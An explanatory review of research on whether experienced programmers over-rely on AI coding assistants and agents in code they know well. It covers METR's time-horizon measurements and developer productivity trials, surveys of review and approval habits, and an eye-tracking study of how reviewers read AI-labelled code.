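# Over-reliance on AI assistance by professional programmers within their own expertise

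## What counts as over-reliance when the programmer is an expert?

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that suggests, writes or explains code at a programmer's request. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code that can turn a plain English description into code that runs. The first popular assistants finished the line or function that the programmer was typing. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, with little or no human input between them.

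Professional programmers now give AI assistants much of their work, including work they could do and judge themselves. They sometimes over-rely on these assistants, which means accepting output that is wrong, or leaving it unchecked when a check was worth the effort. This is harder to explain in someone who has worked on the same code for years than in a beginner, who often can't tell good code from bad.

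### From request to release

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the request along with some of the project's files, and replies with an action, such as opening another file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next action. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is finished or a person stops it. Many agents pause before a risky step and show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve the action.

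Suppose a developer who has maintained a company's billing system for eight years asks an agent to let customers change the currency they pay in. The agent edits a dozen files, writes tests (small programs that check whether the code produces the expected results), runs them, and reports that they pass. The developer can read the edits, try the feature, or do neither. The change then goes into a pull request, which is a request for approval to add it to the project. The pull request shows which lines the agent removed and added, and the company's servers usually run the tests again.

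The change then goes to code review, where a reviewer reads it and can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. The reviewer is normally a colleague, though some teams let people approve their own work and some have an AI system review the change first. After approval, the change joins the main copy of the code and reaches customers with the next release, which may be minutes or months away.

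Suppose the agent's change also recalculates old invoices in the new currency. The tests pass because none of them covers that case. A new hire reading the pull request would have no reason to object. The maintainer knows that the accountants have already closed those invoices, and would see the problem after perhaps a minute with the right file.

This kind of knowledge is why people expect expertise to protect against AI mistakes. When an expert accepts a wrong answer they could have recognised, the cause is something other than ignorance. Perhaps the maintainer never opened the file, or read it and missed the line, or had a doubt and didn't pursue it. Two of the usual explanations are automation bias (following an automated system's advice instead of searching for information oneself) and anchoring (letting the first answer seen influence later judgement). Expertise in this sense is also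 very specific. The same maintainer may be close to a beginner in the company's mobile app, so years in the profession are only a rough guide to what a person could have caught. The clearest cases are own-field tasks, which involve a codebase, language or domain that the programmer already knows well.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The number of mistakes a programmer has to catch depends on how often agents make them, and that has changed fast. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success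 to task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update shows that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves.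 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That working week has to be adjusted for an expert who knows the codebase. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, with little or no knowledge of the project, could finish in two hours. The billing maintainer might finish it in a fraction of that time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, so they include nothing like the unwritten rule about closed invoices.

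Agents do worse where that kind of context matters. Faisal describes one of METR's new tasks, in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own use; staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare different kinds of measures, and neither Epoch's tasks nor METR's evaluation-design task is ordinary programming. Still, the results all suggest that an agent that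 can finish a week-long exercise may get a small change wrong in a system where much depends on local history.

An agent's failures are also concentrated in particular tasks, so succeeding half the time doesn't mean having an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who has learned which tasks an agent reliably fails can read its work on those closely and skim the others.

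### Heavy use, dependence and over-reliance

Discussions of programmers and AI often confuse heavy use, dependence and over-reliance. Heavy use means only that a programmer uses AI often. Dependence means that AI is so much a part of their work that working without it is hard or unwelcome, whether or not they catch its errors. Over-reliance is about whether they catch those errors.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, draw much the same lines, using earlier research on people and technology, for a survey of 119 software practitioners. They define dependence as the integration of a tool into routine practice because it is useful, efficient or necessary, and do not treat it as a problem in itself. Over-reliance, for them, is a mismatch between the user's trust and the system's ability, which leads the user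 to skip independent judgement or verification. They state outright that how often someone uses the system is a different matter. (Their third category, addiction, covers compulsive use despite bad consequences, and so has to do with self-control more than with judging code.)

Heavy use, dependence and over-reliance can each occur without the others. A developer who has an agent write every line and reads it all carefully is a heavy user and may well be dependent, but does not over-rely. Someone who tries an assistant once a month and pastes in a wrong answer unread has over-relied without being a heavy user or dependent.

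Over-reliance is harder to separate from dependence in a questionnaire than on paper. de Souza Santos and colleagues used three questions to measure over-reliance. They asked whether respondents would be comfortable putting AI-generated code into production systems without human review, how often they had put AI ahead of documentation or discussion with peers, and how often they had ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to complete the work. The first question bears directly on over-reliance, but a careful developer could answer "very often" to the one about documentation and still catch every mistake. The researchers also count a respondent who would simply wait for an unavailable tool to come back as showing signs of over-reliance. Under the definitions given here, that is dependence, because waiting for a tool doesn't show whether someone checks its output.

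The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting or redoing sound AI output. A maintainer who rewrites a good function out of general suspicion loses an hour, and if this happens all day, the assistant isn't worth having.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Any piece of AI output is either sound or wrong, and the developer either accepts it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes.

| | Developer accepts it | Developer rejects or redoes it |
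|---|---|---|
| **AI output is sound** | Useful help | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Fault caught |

The table simplifies real reviews, in which people often accept a change after fixing part of it, but it is enough to define two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the developer accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of sound outputs that the developer rejects or redoes.

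Take two developers who each receive 200 changes from an agent, 20 of them faulty.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes accepted (of 180) | 170 | 176 |
| Faulty changes accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5.6% | 2.2% |

A has let through 14 faults and B only 4, a difference that a manager who saw only their similar acceptance rates would miss. A has also rejected more good work, so A is not simply the more trusting of the two. B is better at telling sound changes from faulty ones. Telling A to be more sceptical might just replace some wrongly accepted changes with wrongly rejected ones. A developer who rejected everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero but would get nothing out of the agent.

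Software can easily measure acceptance by logging every click on "accept", but measuring the other two rates requires someone to know which changes were faulty, and in daily work that may not become clear for months. Researchers running experiments therefore plant errors in code, called injected faults, and measure how many of them reviewers find. The choice of denominator matters too. A's 14 accepted faults are 70% of the faulty changes, 7.6% of the accepted changes and 7% of all changes, and any of these figures could be called "over-reliance" in a headline.

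*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clean attempt to count both over-reliance and under-reliance among experts. It reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced human players teamed up with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on their own answer before seeing those of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then settled on a final answer. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of opportunities, and in these cases they demonstrably had the right answer before they saw the AI's. They more often under-relied on the AI, keeping a wrong answer when it could have helped them, in 3.9% of opportunities. The rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer, and strong teams were especially prone to this. An expert's first opinion therefore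 protects against bad advice, but it also leads the expert to reject some good advice.

In another part of the game, the AI teammates could buzz in and answer on their own, and the human players had to decide beforehand whether to mute them. Here the players more often erred by trusting the AI too much. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Gor and colleagues call this kind of choice "delegation", and use "adoption" for deciding whether to accept an answer one can see. A programmer who accepts a suggested function after reading it is adopting, while one who lets an agent change a dozen files and approves the result without opening it is much closer to delegating.

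I would be wrong to apply the 1.7% to programming, because the denominators differ and because a pull request can run to hundreds of lines, compared with a few words for a trivia answer.

Researchers can rarely use the design to study programming either, because a developer who writes a full solution before seeing the assistant's no longer has a reason to use the assistant.

### When a check is worth making

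Programmers don't check everything, nor should they. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, a plan for an interview study, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) point out that AI moves a programmer's effort from writing code to reading, evaluating and repairing it, and that careful evaluation can use up the time the tool saved. Checks vary in strength: a developer can read the code, run it, use an automatic analyser to look for errors, consult the documentation, ask another AI system for a critique, or just notice that the code has a familiar shape. Määttä and colleagues leave open what counts as careful enough under a deadline, but simple arithmetic gives a starting point.

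Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault, d the chance that the check finds the fault if there is one, L the loss if the fault gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the developer pays c for certain and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because some faults slip past. The check is the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss the check prevents on average. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and finds half of all faults.

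| Chance of a fault (p) | Loss if it gets through (L) | Average loss prevented (p × d × L) | Cost of the check (c) | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 hours | Yes |
| 0.5% | 40 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.25 hours | No |
| 0.5% | 400 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 hours | Yes |

If a missed fault would lose 40 hours, checking saves time on average only while more than 1.25% of changes are faulty. If it would lose 400 hours, that threshold falls to 0.125%. Better models can therefore make less checking reasonable for some changes but not all. A developer who stops reading an agent's changes to an internal report page may be responding sensibly to better models, but doing the same in the billing system would be over-reliance.

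Expertise makes a check quicker and more likely to find a fault. Suppose a newcomer to the billing code would need an hour to check a change and would find only a fifth of the faults. At p = 5% and L = 40 hours, the check would prevent an average loss of 0.4 hours but take 1 hour, so it isn't worth making, and the newcomer would do better to ask someone else. The maintainer's quarter-hour check of the same change is easily worth making. Knowing the code well is therefore a reason to check more of it, and an expert who approves a change unread may be over-relying on the assistant even when a newcomer could defensibly do the same.

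"Over-reliance" can mean accepting a faulty change or making a poor decision not to check, and the same arithmetic shows how these differ. Suppose a maintainer receives 200 low-risk changes, with p = 0.5% and L = 40 hours. Checking them all would take 50 hours and prevent an average loss of 20 hours, so skipping the checks is sensible. One fault gets through, as expected. Counted by outcome, the over-reliance rate is 100%, because the maintainer accepted the only faulty change. Conversely, someone who approves payment code unread during a month when the agent happens to make no mistakes has decided badly, but no over-reliance is counted. Experiments can count the four outcomes, but neither a single accepted fault nor a clean record is enough to establish whether the programmer's judgement was good.

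Two of the quantities, d and p, are hard to estimate in practice. The share of faults that a check finds, d, may fall as models improve, if the faults that remain are the subtle ones. In the 400-hour case with p = 0.5%, a check that finds only a tenth of the faults prevents an average loss of 0.2 hours, which is less than the quarter of an hour it takes. The code is still just as dangerous, so the developer needs a better check. No one knows p, the chance of a fault in the next change, and an average over all of an agent's work is a poor substitute when the agent always succeeds at some kinds of task and always fails at others. The developer has to estimate p case by case, from experience of the code and the agent.

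## How well do experienced developers judge AI help on code they know?

Developers need a realistic sense of what the assistant is good for to decide case by case what to check. METR has tested one part of this: whether developers can tell how much time an assistant saves them on their own code. The first group it tested thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### The trial of early 2025

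*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The projects were about ten years old, averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for new contributions.

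Each developer listed bug fixes and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, using the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI. They recorded their screens, put the finished work through the project's usual code review, and reported the total time each task took. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

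Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoids a weakness of earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done if an assistant writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so a plain ratio of average times (34% longer with AI) overstates the effect. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

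log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β compares tasks of equal forecast difficulty with and without AI, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

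| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast (54 people) | −38% |
| Developers' forecast, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these averages, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. Their view had barely changed over months of use.

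The developers had a fair idea which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged the difference AI made. That is hard to learn from experience, because a developer does each task only once and so never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, in which programmers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork finished a self-contained exercise 56% faster with the assistant but estimated the gain at about 35% on average. The exercise was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests, which is very different from maintaining a million lines of old code. Overestimates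 are more common in the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of research on coding assistants and productivity, Wittig (2026) found stronger positive effects in studies of perceived productivity than in objective measurements.

### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. With 16 developers, they couldn't test so many subgroups reliably, and they call the analysis speculative.

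Over-optimism is one of the five. AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so a developer who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The slowdown could persist only if developers didn't notice it or didn't mind.

Familiarity with the task is another factor, and the most relevant one for experts working in their own field. Before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with each type of task, at least in the later half of the study. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best and on those they could do without looking anything up. Experts already do such work quickly, so AI can save them little time. The same developers found AI useful on unfamiliar work. One who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

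The remaining three concern the assistants. They did worse in large, complex projects, much of their output needed repair, and they had no access to what the developers knew but had never written down. One developer described a line that had to stay for backwards compatibility with unusual data, a requirement the model had no information about. The billing maintainer's knowledge of closed invoices is another example.

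Differences between editors, inaccurate time reports and cheating do not explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when timed from screen recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was off limits.

The most common objection was that the developers lacked practice with the tool. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suggested that the trial had mostly caught people on a steep learning curve. The paper offered some support for this, since the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools.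 The support weakened when a second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI, and counting them among the experienced users cuts the group's speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Neither figure means much, because the first comes from one developer and the second from two. Hundreds of hours of practice may well help, but the trial had too few experienced Cursor users to show it.

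### Were the developers deferring to the tool?

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. In the exit survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they modified it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the usable recordings that METR labelled of tasks done with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

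This looks more like overuse than deference. When the developers rejected a suggestion, they tended to try another prompt or to give up and undo the changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and writing the solution by hand, so the attempt wasted time but added no bad code.

The trial didn't measure accepted errors, though, because METR planted no faults and didn't classify the accepted code as correct or incorrect. The evidence that developers read every line is also self-reported, and their self-reports on speed were off by 39 percentage points. Even if they did read every line, they may have missed errors.

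The closest proxy for quality is the time spent on corrections after code review, which averaged 15 minutes for tasks with AI and 9 minutes for tasks without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Becker and colleagues judged the pull requests to be of similar quality. If the developers had been accepting obviously bad code, these projects' reviewers would probably have sent more of it back. But the reviewers, like the developers, could have missed subtle faults.

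Developers may have kept using a tool that slowed them down mainly because it made the work easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% went on using Cursor. Several developers said that taking part in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI, but this seems a weaker explanation, because those who reported using it as normal were slowed by a similar amount. Accepting slower work because it is easier is reasonable for someone who knows it is slower, but these developers thought AI was also saving them time.

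### The second trial

The assistants in that trial were much weaker than today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and the researchers' reasons for not trusting them. The data cover 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks.

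| | Change in completion time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The first row covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back, so the two rows don't compare the same group before and after. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some small or recently started, so their result is less specific to experts working on mature code.

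METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand.

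Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people and makes it harder to tell how much of the reluctance was about AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent in the background while they did something unrelated, and then had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken.

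METR's publications differ slightly on how much to conclude from the data. The February update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025, while METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes them as a sign that newer models speed developers up materially. It seems fairly safe to conclude that there was an improvement, since the missing tasks would push the result the same way, but its size is unknown.

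Developers' sense of where AI helps may have some value. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may be able to rank tasks by how much AI will help while still misjudging the total.

One participant in the first trial had already held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, according to their later account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Such withholding could explain part of the original slowdown. It explains the misjudgement less well, because the developers were estimating AI's effect on the tasks they had actually submitted.

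### Felt and measured speed in 2026

People now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth the time before. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken weeks, but it might not improve the project much.

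Looking back, the same people estimated the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial had forecast a similar gain in speed at about that time, but the measured effect was a slowdown. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Only two had public work that it could examine, and it concluded that both were exaggerating.

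In February, METR (2026) tried to measure time savings without relying on people's impressions. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff, then divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, which a trial of one task at a time would miss.

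METR treats these as soft upper limits because the model usually guessed longer times than people did, and the sessions included only work that staff had chosen to give to an agent. Time spent on other work also reduces the overall gain. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times the normal amount.

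The most recent experiment avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. This pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much time AI saves over working without it. The participants also weren't working on their own code.

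Evidence from inside an AI company also suggests real gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate describes a whole organisation with some of the best tools available, which is quite different from one maintainer working on a familiar project.

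### Unwillingness to work without AI

Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI show dependence on it. One participant in the second trial compared doing too much by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools.

If the tools now save a lot of time, this may be sensible, and it needn't involve accepting bad code. But the refusals don't show on their own that the tools save time, because they depend on what developers expect, and the developers in early 2025 expected savings they weren't getting. The salary figure is even weaker evidence, because METR had a language model guess what respondents earned, some people offered more than their whole estimated wage, and much of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer.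 METR suggests that a future version of the survey could test the answers by taking away some respondents' AI for a month.

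## How closely do experts check AI-written code in their own field?

Most developers in METR's first trial said they read every line of AI-written code, but this was self-reported. Other researchers have since watched professionals use agents, tracked reviewers' eyes and analysed hundreds of thousands of agent sessions. Experienced developers seem to read most of what an agent writes when they know the code well. It is much less clear whether they catch its mistakes, because hardly any of this research counted the ones they missed.

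### Professionals at work with agents

The best evidence that experts stay vigilant comes from Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI system write software without reading the code. The researchers watched 13 developers over video calls, all with at least three years of professional experience and half with nine or more. The developers worked for 45 minutes on tasks they chose, using their usual agents and explaining what they were doing, then answered questions for half an hour. Eight worked on projects from their jobs, and five on open-source or personal projects.

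| | Reviewed every change | Did not necessarily read the code | Had no agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task within their expertise (9 people) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Task outside it (4 people) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The three who didn't necessarily read the code still kept track of the agent's decisions, tried out the resulting program, and in two cases refused to let the agent install extra packages. One used a debugger to track down a fault in the agent's code. Their approach may have been sensible, since a newcomer to the code may learn more from running it than from reading it.

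The developers also gave the agent work in small pieces. A typical participant asked for about two steps per prompt. Two participants had plans of around 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. When the nine experts found something they didn't like, five told the agent to fix it and four edited the code by hand.

The paper is inconsistent about one participant, P9, who was moving a project from one library of interface components to another. The methods section lists P9 among those working outside their professional domain, but the participant table and the results count P9 as an expert. If the methods section is right, all eight experts reviewed every change and so did one of the five people on unfamiliar tasks, which makes the contrast between the groups weaker but still large.

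I think the 45-minute sessions are a bigger problem.

Participants knew that two researchers were watching and might ask about anything on the screen. Explaining code aloud more or less requires reading it. They didn't have to finish the task, and the sessions were too short to show how they would review the thirtieth change of a long day. It seems safe to conclude that these developers can review every change and consider it the right way to work, but not that they always do.

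Like METR, Huang and colleagues planted no faults and didn't check the accepted code for errors. One participant said that agents had helped him finish a migration in three days instead of two weeks, and that he didn't think the team had caught a single bug since. That could mean the code had no bugs or that nobody noticed them.

The same paper reports a survey of 99 developers with an average of 12.8 years of professional experience. The researchers deliberately sought enthusiasts, emailing 4,141 people who had contributed to, bookmarked or copied AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 249 replied. On average, respondents said they had to change the agent's code about half the time, and none said that agents could replace human decision-making.

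It is hard to say which way the choice of enthusiasts biases the answers. People who like agents might trust them too much, which would make their caution more impressive. But they have had more practice than most, and may want to make agent use look disciplined. The survey asked how often people modified the code, not how much they read, so the evidence about reading comes mainly from the 13 observations and comments some respondents volunteered.

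### What developers say they check

Surveys of less selected groups show more mixed results. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. They reported checking more consistently than novices, who mostly answered "often", and only non-developers said they never check.

Some of those omissions are probably reasonable. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. One said he read and approved every line because colleagues making decisions about a larger system would expect him to know exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed agents' changes to an old codebase more strictly than a person's. But for prototypes and demonstrations, where a missed fault would do little harm, some were happy to accept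 whatever the agent produced.

The interviews also turned up shortcuts that are harder to defend. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Several judged the agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand, which assumes the agent followed it. Neither shortcut would have exposed the mistake in the billing example, where the tests passed and the plan might have looked sensible. Reviewing the code properly is also tiring, because an agent may change something else when it fixes a problem, and developers felt they had to reread the whole change each time.

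In a survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, most of the 119 practitioners said they would not be comfortable putting AI-generated code into production without human review, and some others would do so only for non-critical tasks. Yet about half relied on AI in a different way, often turning to it before documentation or colleagues. Senior practitioners did this noticeably less than the others.

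Asking an AI before asking a colleague can remove a chance to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the maintainer of a billing system has forgotten that the accountants closed last year's invoices. A colleague might mention it in a short conversation, but an assistant that has never seen that information can't. The maintainer could then review the code carefully and approve it without noticing the mistake.

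These answers call for some caution. de Souza Santos and colleagues wanted to explore the range of people's experiences, and they say their figures are not estimates of how common each behaviour is. The ratings also fit poorly with what people wrote in their own words. For most of the questions about compulsive use, including one about irritability when AI was unavailable, more than half of respondents chose "often" or "very often". But when asked what a day without AI would be like, 35 of the 119 described little or no effect, and few mentioned any emotional reaction. Some people may simply have tended to choose high ratings.

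An agent can also do damage that leaves no trace in the code, such as deleting data or reading a file of passwords. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 203 users of coding agents how they approved actions as well as how they reviewed code. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other users. That difference could easily be due to chance.

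People working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Wu and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, and they count it as a habit rather than an error. Even so, someone who reads code carefully may not be careful about everything else the agent does.

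Wu and colleagues also found limits to what people meant by careful review:

- 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Since 105 people called themselves careful reviewers and 140 agreed with this statement, at least 42 of the 203 must have done both.
- 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.
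- 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

A developer can review code carefully without reading every line, for instance by concentrating on the riskiest files. But developers who say they review carefully evidently read quite different amounts of the code. The survey included many people with only a few years of experience, and the results don't separate familiar code from unfamiliar code, so they are weak evidence about experts in particular.

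*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that the methods scientists reported using to check AI-generated code hardly varied with programming experience. Just over half described running the code, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Their confidence in their checking did vary with experience, but it had no reliable connection with the methods they reported. Scientists work with less formal review than most software teams do, so these figures may not apply to those teams. The lack of connection between confidence and method is still a reason to be wary when developers describe how carefully they check code.

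### What reviewers' eyes do

Eye tracking gives a more direct measure of how people read code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI, with the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or Copilot came out, and the researchers then adapted it for the experiment.

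Some reviewers saw the passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it. Any consistent difference in how they read it would therefore come from their beliefs about who wrote it, not from the code.

The eye tracker recorded fixations and saccades. In a fixation, the eye stays on one spot, here for more than 200 milliseconds, which suggests that the reader is taking in what is there. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Readers usually make short jumps when reading closely and long ones when skimming. Khojah and colleagues measured how long people reviewed a passage by total fixation time, and how thoroughly by the length of the jumps.

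Reviewers looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complicated. The label increased fixation time by about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and by about 5 seconds (33%) on a denser six-line passage. It made no real difference on very short passages. Reviewers' eye jumps stayed about the same length throughout, at 85 to 110 pixels, or roughly four or five words.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made people spend more time without making them more thorough. That may be a little harsh, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same average length but has arguably checked it more carefully. The researchers also cite earlier work in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. But some of the extra time may have had little to do with suspicion. The label included a prompt, which 14 reviewers used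 either to check whether the code did what the prompt asked or to understand what the code was for.

The study can't show whether the extra time was useful, because a reviewer might have looked at a faulty line for 20 seconds and still approved it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file to make the reviews realistic, but they didn't score how many of them the reviewers found. They also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

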